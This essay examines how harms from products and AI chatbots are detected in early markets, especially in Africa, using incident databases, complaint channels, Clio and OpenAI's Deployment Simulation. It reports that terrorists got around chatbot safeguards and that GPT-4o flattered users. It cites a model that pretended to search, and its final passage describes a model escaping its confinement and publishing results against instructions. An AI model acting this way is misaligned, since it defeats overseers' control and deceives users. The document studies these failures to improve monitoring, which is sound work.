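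Facebook ended the test on 1 March 2018, after 133 days, and never expanded it. *Facebook Just Ended This Big News Feed Test* (Vanian, 2018) reports that Adam Mosseri, who ran the news feed, gave user surveys as the main reason. Users had said they were less satisfied and that two feeds did not bring them closer to friends and family. According to The Express Tribune, Mosseri also acknowledged feedback that the test had made important information harder to reach. Publishers made the harm public within days, but Facebook continued the test for another four months, and the surveys may have mattered more than the publishers' protests.

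In January 2018, before the test had ended, Facebook extended part of the change to its users in general and began showing them more posts from friends and fewer from news outlets and businesses. A developer can drop a product that attracts complaints and still release a milder version of it everywhere.

### Worldcoin, 2021–2025

Worldcoin, co-founded by Sam Altman, scans people's irises with a metal ball called the Orb. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, wants to give everyone digital proof that they are human, and offered cryptocurrency to people who signed up. The company tested the Orb in about two dozen countries, more than half of them developing. By October 2021 it had scanned more than 100,000 people.

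In April 2022, BuzzFeed News and *MIT Technology Review* published separate investigations of Worldcoin. For the *MIT Technology Review* article, *How Worldcoin recruited its first half a million test users*, Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi interviewed more than 35 people in six countries, including Indonesia, Kenya and Sudan. They found that recruiters had misled people, collected more personal data than the company acknowledged, and failed to obtain meaningful consent. BuzzFeed News found users who felt cheated because they had not received the money they expected.

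Users noticed missing money much more easily than any loss of privacy. Someone whose iris has been scanned feels no effect, and if the data leaks years later and is used for fraud, that person may never connect the fraud with the scan. The journalists could describe how the company collected the data, but not what harm would follow, which is still unknown.

Worldcoin kept expanding despite bad publicity. In May 2023, Kenya's data protection commissioner told the company to stop collecting data from its scans. Worldcoin had about two million sign-ups by 24 July, when it launched its currency and announced that it would bring Orbs to more cities. Large crowds queued in Nairobi for tokens worth roughly $50. Kenya's government suspended the scans on 2 August, about 16 months after the press investigations. By then the company had signed up some 350,000 Kenyans.

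Kenyan police closed their investigation of Worldcoin in 2024 without charges. On 5 May 2025, in a case brought by the Katiba Institute, Kenya's High Court ruled that the company had broken the law by collecting biometric data without adequately assessing the risks, and that paying people had undermined their consent. It gave the company seven days to delete the data. As with TikTok Lite, an inadequate risk assessment was enough for action without proof of injury, but the court ruled almost two years after the scans had stopped. Regulators in Spain and Hong Kong had halted scans in 2024, but Worldcoin continued elsewhere and launched in the United States in 2025.

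### Who noticed and who could act

In each case, someone close to the product had doubts long before expansion stopped. Doctors in the Kano hospital objected during the trial, and Filipino doctors warned about Dengvaxia. Kenya's data regulator wrote to Tools for Humanity two months before the crowds gathered in Nairobi. These concerns would count towards the capture rate, because they reached people who could have paused the product. A better complaint channel would have helped little if those receiving complaints were unwilling to act.

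The harm from Explore Feed came to light fastest, probably because it fell on publishers. Readers in the same countries experienced the same test and mostly did not notice it. Publishers had an audience and took daily measurements, and the effects of these two advantages are hard to separate. Slovakia, one of the six countries, was also an EU member with a lively press. Without it, publishers in Guatemala or Cambodia might have needed longer to get the world's attention. Including one country with strong complaint channels in the first stage may therefore help the others, provided that the harm also occurs in that country.

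Local reporters and activists stopped the Indian project in eight months, even though the girls who died came from villages with few connections to power, so poor people's troubles do not always stay hidden. A child's death is conspicuous, and a recent injection is easy to blame. But the vaccine probably did not cause those deaths, while the vaccine injury that the evidence does support, from Dengvaxia, came to light through stored blood. People complain about events they can see and explain, whether or not the explanation is right.

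### The harms missing from the list

These five cases cannot show how often harm is detected, because all five are known only because something came to light. A product that hurt people in 2016 without anyone noticing cannot be on the list. The share of known cases that were detected would be 100% whether the true detection rate was 90% or 2%.

The same selection distorts the pattern of recorded harms. Suppose there are 100 harmful products, of which 20 hurt organised groups such as publishers and 80 hurt scattered individuals. If 90% of the harms to organised groups surface and 5% of the harms to individuals do, a historian will find 18 cases involving organised groups and four involving individuals. It will look as if harmful products mostly affect organised groups. If harms to individuals stopped surfacing altogether, the historian would find 18 cases instead of 22 and could not tell that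 anything had changed.

Recorded delays also understate how long harms take to surface. Suppose that delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of ten years, and that a group of harms began five years ago. Only 39% will have surfaced by now, after an average of 2.3 years. Anyone studying only those cases would conclude that harms surface more than four times as fast as they do.

To estimate a rate, researchers would have to start with launches rather than known scandals. They could list every product that a group of companies released first in certain countries in a given year, then check each one for harm by the same method, whether or not anyone had complained. The five cases can still show how harm comes to light and where warnings stop being passed on. In the table, the delay is the time from first exposure until the harm or suspicion became widely known.

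| Case | People exposed | Who raised concerns early | How it became public | Delay | What happened to expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trovan, Nigeria | About 200 children in the trial, nearly half on Trovan, 1996 | Doctors Without Borders staff | *Washington Post* investigation | Over 4½ years | US approval in 1997; restricted in 1999 over liver damage |
| HPV vaccines, India | 24,777 girls, from July 2009 | Health activists and local reporters | Local newspapers, then parliament | About 8 months | Project suspended in 2010; national campaign in 2026 |
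| Dengvaxia, Philippines | Over 800,000 children, from April 2016 | Filipino doctors and dengue researchers | Sanofi's reanalysis of trial blood samples | Nearly 20 months | Campaign suspended; use elsewhere limited to people who had had dengue |
| Explore Feed, six countries | Facebook users and publishers, from October 2017 | Publishers | A Slovak journalist's blog post | Days | Test ended after 133 days; milder change made worldwide |
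| Worldcoin, about two dozen countries | About 500,000 people by early 2022 | Users and journalists | Two press investigations | About a year | Continued; Kenya suspended it in 2023 and a court ordered deletion in 2025 |

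## What public records of AI incidents show by country

Public databases of AI incidents contain thousands of cases, which researchers can sort by country. But like the five case histories, they include only harms that somebody noticed and reported publicly. A country may have few entries because its people suffered little harm, or because few journalists there wrote about it.

### How two databases collect cases

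The AI Incident Database depends on people who submit links, mostly to news articles. Mengesha and colleagues report that by mid-2026 it had recorded 1,460 incidents and received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors come across an article about an AI failure and submit it, though some use keyword alerts or search for non-English stories with machine translation. Editors then decide what counts as an incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that most people had submitted only one report, while a handful had submitted hundreds, and that the most active were current or former editors. Coverage of a small country may therefore depend on whether one or two people follow its news.

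The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a more automated system called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then discard irrelevant events and sort the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have. Another model uses three articles about each event to fill in details such as the country. By mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit cases, but so far the monitor relies on news.

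The number of entries partly reflects how long journalists covered an event, because the monitor adds articles to an existing entry for only four days and later articles are likely to become separate entries. A death in the United States that leads to a lawsuit and months of coverage can therefore appear several times, while an event that one Kenyan newspaper covers once can appear only once.

A single entry can also cover harm to thousands of people. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Harms spread thinly across a society are even harder to record, because it may be that no individual can see that anything happened.

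### Africa's share of the records

*Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) reports that between February 2020 and July 2026, African countries accounted for on average about 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD monitor and 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database. Most of these African incidents were deepfakes, scams and fraud. If the AI Incident Database has 1,460 incidents, 4.2% is about 60, or roughly one per African country in six and a half years, which is far too few for a developer to judge how a product is doing in any one country.

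Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, about 18% of the world's population. Per person, the OECD monitor records incidents in Africa about 6% as often as elsewhere, and the AI Incident Database about 20% as often. Few of the reports in the World Health Organization's drug database came from Africa, and few of the early appeals to Meta's Oversight Board came from sub-Saharan Africa.

Africa's share of incidents differs threefold between the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor. Both cover the same continent, so the difference must come from how they define and collect cases. Iradukunda notes that the AI Incident Database's editors scan African news sources and fact-checking services, which suggests that searching local sources helps find African incidents. Duplicate entries about events in other regions may also lower Africa's share in the OECD monitor.

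Searching local sources may also affect which harms appear. Fact-checkers look for fake images and videos, and a deepfake of a politician is made for the public to see. Iradukunda argues that harms inside less visible institutions are harder to discover and probably under-reported, which could explain why deepfakes and scams dominate the African entries.

### Comparing incidents with AI use

Fewer people use AI in Africa than in most other regions, so a comparison by population may exaggerate the gap. Microsoft uses anonymised telemetry, the data its products send back automatically, to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, and adjusts for differences in devices, operating systems and internet access. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the global share at 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. The share rose to 18.8% in the second quarter,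 with 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

Microsoft's first-quarter estimates differ widely between African countries. The South African news site TechCentral reports them as 23.1% in South Africa, 14.8% in Egypt, 10.1% in Nigeria, 8.7% in Kenya, and below 8% in Ethiopia, Tanzania and Uganda.

Suppose the African average was 10%. Africa has about 16% of the world's working-age people, so it would have about 9% of the world's AI users. If all users were equally likely to suffer harm, about 9% of incidents would occur in Africa. We can use the actual shares to calculate how often each database records a harm in Africa relative to one elsewhere. The table also shows the result if the harm per African user were half or double the rate elsewhere.

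| Harm per African user, relative to users elsewhere | Relative capture rate, OECD monitor | Relative capture rate, AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 27% | 89% |
| Equal | 13% | 44% |
| Double | 7% | 22% |

If harm per user is equal, an African average of 8% or 12% instead of 10% would give a relative capture rate of 11% to 17% for the OECD monitor and 36% to 57% for the AI Incident Database.

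Harm per user could be higher in Africa because AI models tend to be less safe in low-resource languages. Iradukunda cites research in which models gave speakers of these languages advice on building bombs and committing financial fraud. A user without a doctor nearby may also be less able to check a chatbot's medical advice.

But harm per user could also be lower. Microsoft's figure counts everyone who used a generative AI product during the quarter, whether they tried a chatbot once or talked to one for hours every day. If African users spend less time with AI, they are less exposed to its faults. The databases also include accidents with self-driving cars and wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and most African countries probably have fewer of these systems than the United States or China.

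The number of AI users may be the wrong measure of exposure to scams, because a person can lose money to a deepfake video without using AI, and the scammer may live on another continent. The number of people with a phone is a closer measure, and Africa's share of those is probably nearer its share of the population. Since scams and deepfakes make up most of the African records, the 13% and 44% in the table may be too high.

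Exposure is also hardest to measure in the countries with the fewest incident records. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), Microsoft lacks enough data for some countries and gives them their region's average. As a result, several countries in sub-Saharan Africa have identical values. The estimates describe AI use in 2026, while the incidents go back to 2020.

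The calculation is therefore too rough to give a capture rate, but it suggests that the OECD monitor is less complete in Africa than elsewhere. If it were equally complete, African users would have to suffer only 13% as much harm as other users, which is hard to believe if models are less safe in many African languages. The equivalent figure for the AI Incident Database is 44%, which lighter use in Africa might explain.

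### A harm that no victim would report

Some harms become public only because someone investigates them. Iradukunda describes a July 2026 report that Boko Haram, a terrorist group in West and Central Africa, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other AI models to plan attacks and to design and repair weapons, and had found ways around their safeguards. The group had no reason to complain about the models, and victims could not have known that a chatbot helped plan an attack.

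People use the same models all over the world, so a method that works for one terrorist group may work for others. Iradukunda argues that incidents in Africa can therefore serve as warnings for other regions. As in a staged rollout, this works only if someone in the first region records what happened.

### Separating harm from exposure

The number of recorded incidents may rise because AI has become more dangerous, because more people are using it, or because journalists are paying more attention. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorted the monitor's reports into 14 themes and found that some gained coverage relative to others while some lost it. Harm did not necessarily decline in the themes that lost coverage.

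Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for separating these explanations. The analyst first writes a question in a fixed form, such as "Among conversations in which users ask a chatbot for medical advice, how many contain a dangerous answer per year?" The first part defines the exposure, *E*, and the second part defines the harm, *H*. The analyst estimates both for two periods and calculates how the harm per exposure changed:

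(*H*₂/*H*₁) ÷ (*E*₂/*E*₁)

A result below 1 means that the product caused less harm per use, even if total harm increased.

The best estimates come from direct measurement, such as official crash records. If no single source is complete, the analyst combines partial sources, such as surveys and company statistics. If those are also missing, experts can suggest a plausible range. The analyst should not give an estimate if the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom or if the experts cannot agree. News databases provide only a lower limit, since the true harm cannot be less than what people have recorded.

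The analyst gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true value probably lies between half and twice the estimate. A computer then draws many random values from these ranges and counts how often harm per exposure rises or falls. A draw counts as unclassifiable if either trend is almost flat.

### A few company figures and many news stories

Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to American conversations about self-harm. Their estimates, described earlier, imply that the share of these conversations that included a harmful response fell from about 60% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, there was a 59% chance that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen. There was a 10% chance that both had risen, and the remaining 32% could not be classified.

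The estimates depend mostly on OpenAI's figures for users in distress, combined with outside estimates of how many people use each chatbot. Individual reports have almost no effect on them. In the AI Incident Database, the researchers found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, and only six of those 12 concerned individual people. In the OECD monitor, they found eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained from 2024 and three from 2025.

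Dividing six cases by the estimated 4 million harmful conversations in 2025 would not give a capture rate, because most harmful responses do not lead to an injury. The estimate also depends heavily on data that OpenAI chose to publish. A different figure from the company could have changed it completely, far more than another dozen news stories would have.

Even in the United States, the number of chatbot users is uncertain. The researchers' method implies 243 million weekly users there by December 2025. Microsoft estimates that 28.3% of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of that year, or about 60 million people. The larger figure can count someone who uses three chatbots three times, and the smaller one excludes children under 15 and people over 64, but these differences probably don't explain a fourfold gap. Even if an error in the user count leaves the trend intact,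 it changes the estimated risk per user, which a developer needs when deciding whether a product is safe enough to expand.

In many early markets, an analyst would know even less. Suppose the number of users, the share who ask about self-harm and the share of harmful answers could each lie anywhere within a tenfold range. The product of the three highest values would be 1,000 times the product of the three lowest, so the analyst should abstain. If the three errors are independent, they are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction, and the range narrows to about a factor of 54. The analyst could then make a very rough estimate.

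Abstaining is useful because it prevents a lack of data from being mistaken for a lack of harm. Mengesha and colleagues also abstained on deepfake scams, partly because attackers do not reveal themselves and failed attacks go unreported. Deepfake scams are one of the main types of harm in Africa's records, so the method may be unable to show whether the danger is growing even where African incidents are easiest to find.

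The method is also designed to compare two periods, so an analyst who used it to compare two places, such as Kenya and the United States, would first have to correct for the difference in reporting.

### What larger collections leave out

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents that harmed or endangered children. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 47 from the AI Incident Database, and 141 from a third collection, AIAAIC. About a third of all the incidents involved sexualised images or sexual exploitation. In 2023, for example, students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to turn ordinary photographs of girls at their school into fake nudes. The girls had never used the app, so its developer could not have learned of the harm from complaints by its users.

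The researchers did not record the country of each incident, and their sources were mostly in English. If African cases made up the same share as in the OECD monitor overall, only about 15 of the 1,143 incidents from that source would be African, although more than a quarter of the world's children live in Africa. Every case was reported by someone other than the child, such as a journalist or a court. Jiao and colleagues warn that harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone would report.

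Companies' own reports do little to fill these gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gathered 9,001 AI incidents and compared 1,901 of them with the risk reports that companies must file with the US financial regulator. In half of these cases, the company had not mentioned that type of risk before the incident or in its next report. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%.

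These reports exist to inform investors, so they mostly cover harms that could cost the company money. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms reduced traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not mention that type of risk in its reports before or after the changes. The publishers could measure their losses, as publishers could during Facebook's Explore Feed test, but those losses would not necessarily matter to Alphabet's investors.

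Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Their comparison also leaves out companies that do not file with the US regulator, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the comparison except Alphabet. The results therefore provide little evidence about a local lender or hospital that uses AI in an early market.

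Developers do not necessarily respond to publicised incidents either. The AI Incident Database began recording developers' public responses in 2023, and by March 2025 only 5.8% of new incidents had one, according to Richards and colleagues. They also found tentative evidence that organisations receive more substantial responses than individual users.

### Who has a legal duty to report

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents. Providers of high-risk systems, such as certain AI tools used in hiring or education, must report to national authorities under Article 73. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report to the EU's AI Office under Article 55. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish these reports, and that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would consider serious.

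The EU has since delayed many of the duties for high-risk systems. An amending law moved the main deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that AI systems that fall under existing EU product rules have until 2 August 2028. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the duties for high-risk systems. The delay does not apply to the general-purpose models covered by Article 55.

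Under the amendment, the AI Office will also receive serious incident reports about AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both, and about AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. This could make it easier to notice the same fault in several EU countries. But Article 73 sends reports to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred, so it does not create a similar record for Kenya or Laos.

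American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply only to a few developers of the most advanced models. They require reports of catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, but do not require anyone to publish the reports. If a chatbot gave wrong medicine doses to one family at a time, the harm would probably not have to be reported, even if many people were injured in total.

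Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with a duty to report AI incidents as of May 2026. They did not list a 2024 Colorado law that, according to Paeth and colleagues, requires developers and users of AI systems to report algorithmic discrimination. Even counting Colorado, all these laws come from the EU and American states. In most of the countries that received ChatGPT Go in its first stages, public records of AI harm still depend on someone choosing to publish what happened.

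## How AI developers detect harm without complaints, and in which languages

A chatbot's developer has information that drug companies and newspapers lack, because its servers process every conversation. It already has the parent's question about the sick child and the answer with the wrong dose. If software can identify such answers, the capture rate no longer depends on complaints, the local press or local courts.

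This is a serious objection to much of the worry about weak complaint channels. In the earlier example of 50 harmed users among a million, software that recognised 80% of the harmful conversations would find 40 cases, while complaints would reveal only five, even at a capture rate of 10%. It is less clear that software can recognise harm as well in Lao or Amharic as in English.

### Ratings

The simplest tool is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below an answer. The developer can use the ratings to compare versions of a model and to train the next one. But a thumbs-down is a form of complaint. A parent who believes a wrong answer has no reason to press thumbs-down, and may even press thumbs-up.

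In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o after being partly misled by favourable user ratings. The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the full release, it gave the update to a small share of users and compared them with a control group, much as Uber does with new features. These users seemed to like the update, and OpenAI's automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

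Within days, users were posting examples of ChatGPT praising bad ideas and encouraging risky decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update about three days after releasing it. The company had access to an enormous number of conversations, but it learned how serious the problem was from public complaints. If it had released the update first in a country where few people post about chatbots in a language its staff can read, the ratings would have supported a wider release.

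### Classifiers and users in distress

A classifier is software that sorts text into categories. To build one, the developer defines the harm, collects examples that experts have labelled, and trains or instructs a model to recognise similar cases. The developer then runs the classifier on all conversations or a random sample, and people check some of the results.

OpenAI used this approach to estimate how many people in distress use ChatGPT, which it could not have done from complaints. In October 2025 it reported that in a given week about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so these shares correspond to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

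The figures describe users in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them, and many would have been in distress anyway. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in method can alter the estimates considerably. Clinicians judging whether ChatGPT had responded well agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose each of the million users in the example has 20 conversations, and 50 of the 20 million conversations are harmful. A classifier that recognises 80% of the harmful ones but also flags 1 in 1,000 of the others would flag 40 harmful conversations and about 20,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 500 flagged conversations would be harmful. A second model can sort through the flagged conversations, but the developer still needs people who read the language to check its work. Social platforms often have few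 such people for smaller languages.

OpenAI gave its distress estimates for all users together, not by country or language. Differences in the classifier's recall would distort a comparison between countries, just as differences in the capture rate distort a comparison of complaints. Suppose 0.15% of users in each of two countries show signs of suicidal planning, and the classifier finds 80% of cases in one country's language and 20% in the other's. The developer would measure rates of 0.12% and 0.03%, and might wrongly conclude that these signs were much less common in the second country.

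The developer can measure recall, unlike the capture rate of complaints. Checking a random sample by hand is slow. If 0.15% of users are affected, speakers of the language would have to read the conversations of about 33,000 users to find 50 real cases. Writing test conversations with known answers, as Global Witness did with its advertisements, is faster, but invented conversations may be easier to classify than real ones.

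### Clio

Classifiers look for harms that somebody has already thought of. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find unexpected patterns in how people use its chatbot, Claude, without having staff read the raw conversations. It works as follows:

1. A model summarises each conversation in a sample, leaving out private details, and records attributes such as the topic and language.
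2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and groups them.
3. A model gives each group a title and description.
4. The system drops groups that contain too few users or conversations, and another model removes any that still reveal private information.
5. The system arranges the remaining groups into broader categories, which analysts can browse on a map or sort by attributes such as language.

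Anthropic's safety staff use a version without the privacy filters in the fourth step, and a few authorised people can trace a suspicious group back to individual accounts. The whole process cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, so a developer could afford to run it separately for every early market.

Anthropic has used Clio to find misuse that no single conversation would have revealed. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they showed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Detecting it did not require the people who would have seen the spam to use Claude or complain. Anthropic also ran Clio after releasing a feature in October 2024 that let Claude operate a computer, because it did not assume it had foreseen every risk.

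Clio can also reveal weaknesses in classifiers. Anthropic had a model score conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared the scores with the classifiers' decisions. The classifiers had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group of role-plays with sensitive themes. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules prohibited.

But Clio needs a pattern across many conversations, so Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding rare events, even very serious ones, and cannot prove that a harmful behaviour is absent. Their published example summaries also describe what the user asked for, so an answer with a wrong dose would probably be summarised as a request for advice on children's medicine, alongside thousands of correct answers.

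The 2024 version of Clio could compare languages, but to protect privacy it did not support analysis by geography. An analyst could therefore study Hindi conversations, but could not separate English conversations in India from those in the United States. Anthropic has since published figures on how people in different countries use Claude, which suggests the obstacle is not technical. Those figures describe the tasks people use Claude for and do not measure how often its answers harm them.

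### Deployment Simulation

Clio analyses conversations that have already taken place. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation uses past conversations to predict how a new model will behave before its release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain the method:

1. Take a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model, with the conversation leading up to each one, and delete everything after it.
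2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Use an AI grader to count known kinds of misbehaviour, and treat the results as a forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including encouraging self-harm, reinforcing delusions and lying about tool use. Because the conversations were real, the model rarely seemed to detect that it was being tested. When asked, GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests.

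OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 answers would be about 7 or 15. Among types of prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in seven.

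Some errors were much larger. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The actual rate was 35.2. They predicted that answers encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance would fall from 12.6 to 10.6 per 100,000, but the rate rose to 32.1. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model. Most of the largest errors came from technical differences between the simulation and the real product, which OpenAI expects to reduce.

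For the parent with the sick child, the categories are a bigger problem, because none of the 20 covers unintentional errors. The closest, "fabricated facts", counts a false statement only if the model's own reasoning indicates that it is untrue, so it misses a wrong dose when the reasoning doesn't indicate the error. OpenAI says the method could measure any property of an answer, so it could add medical accuracy, but the grader would then have to understand the language and be able to identify the right dose.

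The 1.3 million conversations come from a period that includes ChatGPT Go's entire expansion from India to the rest of the world. The sample probably contains some Go subscribers, so a breakdown by country would have been useful evidence about that rollout, but Williams and colleagues give no results by country or language. OpenAI had removed information that could identify users or their accounts, which may have made countries hard to compare, but the language of a conversation is visible in its text.

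### How small languages disappear in a large sample

An overall result can hide a serious fault in a small language. Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from after its release, and assumed that their search would find any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times among them. A behaviour expected to occur 20 times has only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The search could therefore reliably find behaviours with a rate of at least 1 in 35,000 conversations.

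The same calculation works for each language. The table shows how common a fault confined to one language would have to be for the same search to find it reliably.

| Language's share of the sample | Conversations in that language | Rarest fault reliably found |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 700,000 | 1 in 35,000 |
| 10% | 70,000 | 1 in 3,500 |
| 1% | 7,000 | 1 in 350 |
| 0.1% | 700 | 1 in 35 |

Suppose Lao makes up 0.1% of the sample, and 1 in 100 Lao conversations contains a dangerous new kind of answer. The sample would contain seven such cases on average, with an 83% chance of fewer than ten. The search could miss a fault that would alarm anyone who looked only at the Lao conversations.

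The developer can correct this by sampling more Lao conversations. With 100,000 of them, the search could find a fault that affects 1 in 5,000. For rare failures in general, Williams and colleagues similarly suggest sampling the riskiest conversations more heavily and then adjusting the estimates. But a new early market may not have 100,000 past conversations to sample. The method also replays what earlier users asked, and new users may ask different things.

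Outside researchers can also try the method. OpenAI's researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In a related post, OpenAI notes that volunteered chats may under-represent sensitive uses. A local university could build a similar collection in its own language, but it might get few conversations about suicide or debt.

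### How well the tools read other languages

Sampling more Lao only helps if the software understands it. The best published figures on Clio come from a test with 19,476 artificial conversations, divided almost evenly among 15 languages. Clio had to assign each conversation to the right one of 20 topics. This selection covers the full range of results:

| Language | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| English | 95.4% |
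| Spanish | 95.0% |
| Hindi | 94.1% |
| Arabic | 93.9% |
| Afrikaans | 93.7% |
| Turkish | 93.5% |
| Georgian | 92.7% |

Clio made about 60% more errors in Georgian than in English, but it was still right more than 90% of the time. Georgian has only a few million speakers, so this suggests that software does not need huge numbers of users in a language to sort conversations by topic.

The test was easier than real monitoring, though. Claude wrote the conversations that Clio, which also runs on Claude, had to read. Real users misspell words, mix languages and write Hindi in Latin letters. The topics in the table were also harmless. In a second test, with topics such as illegal drugs and dangerous home medical procedures, overall accuracy fell to 84%, and Tamkin and colleagues do not break it down by language. They think accuracy fell partly because Claude was reluctant to write such conversations,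 which made the test material worse. The 15 languages did not include Lao, Khmer, Bengali, Urdu, Thai or Vietnamese, the main languages of several countries in ChatGPT Go's October expansion. Today's models probably read most of these better than the 2024 models did, but recognising a topic is still much easier than recognising a wrong answer.

Government AI safety institutes from several countries tested this more directly in a joint exercise in 2025. They gave two openly available models more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts tested whether the models would help with crimes or reveal private information, and whether attempts to get around their safeguards would succeed. Both an AI grader and human reviewers judged the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability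 of the AI grader compared with the human reviewers. A developer that used only the AI grader could therefore mistake a difference in grading for a difference in safety. Because the models were older ones, the exercise is better evidence for having people check AI graders than for how much safeguards differ between languages today.

The UN's scientific panel described medical translations that rendered antibiotics as insecticides and confused categories of disease, according to Orembo. The panel also warned that AI systems are least predictable in low-resource settings. If a chatbot mistranslates a Lao word for an antibiotic as "insecticide", a grader built on the same model may make the same mistake and accept the answer. Such a grader will tend to miss the errors that the chatbot is most likely to make. Using a different company's model as the grader might help, unless both models were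 trained on the same few texts in that language.

### What conversation records leave out

Even if a developer interpreted every conversation correctly, it would not know what happened afterward. The parent might give the wrong dose, notice the mistake on the packet, or ask a pharmacist. Someone has to follow the patients to find out, as researchers did in a study of Kenyan clinics. Users sometimes return and describe what happened, but those the advice hurt most may be the least likely to return.

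Developers also leave out many conversations. For the forecasts, Williams and colleagues excluded users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, as well as temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore miss conversations in which a patient uploads a test result or a prescription. These exclusions protect privacy, and dropping them might lose a developer the trust of people who now describe their problems openly. But someone who chooses a temporary chat to discuss an abusive partner may be at greater risk than the average user.

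The largest gap may be products that other companies build on the model. A hospital or lender in an early market might send its customers' questions to OpenAI through an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another's. The forecasts excluded this traffic too. Anthropic runs Clio for safety on some of the traffic customers send directly to its API, but excludes certain trusted organisations whose agreements prevent it from keeping their data. Even when the developer can see the request, it may not know that the lender refused someone a loan. The applicant may not know that a model was involved, and so cannot complain to its developer.

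### When the company watches closely

OpenAI had almost ideal conditions for detecting misbehaviour in an internal trial it described in July 2026. Some of its staff used a model designed to work alone for long periods, and the company monitored the model's actions. The model got around restrictions meant to confine it to a closed environment. In one case it published its results on a public website, although it had been told to share them only inside the company. OpenAI's tests before the trial had not revealed this behaviour.

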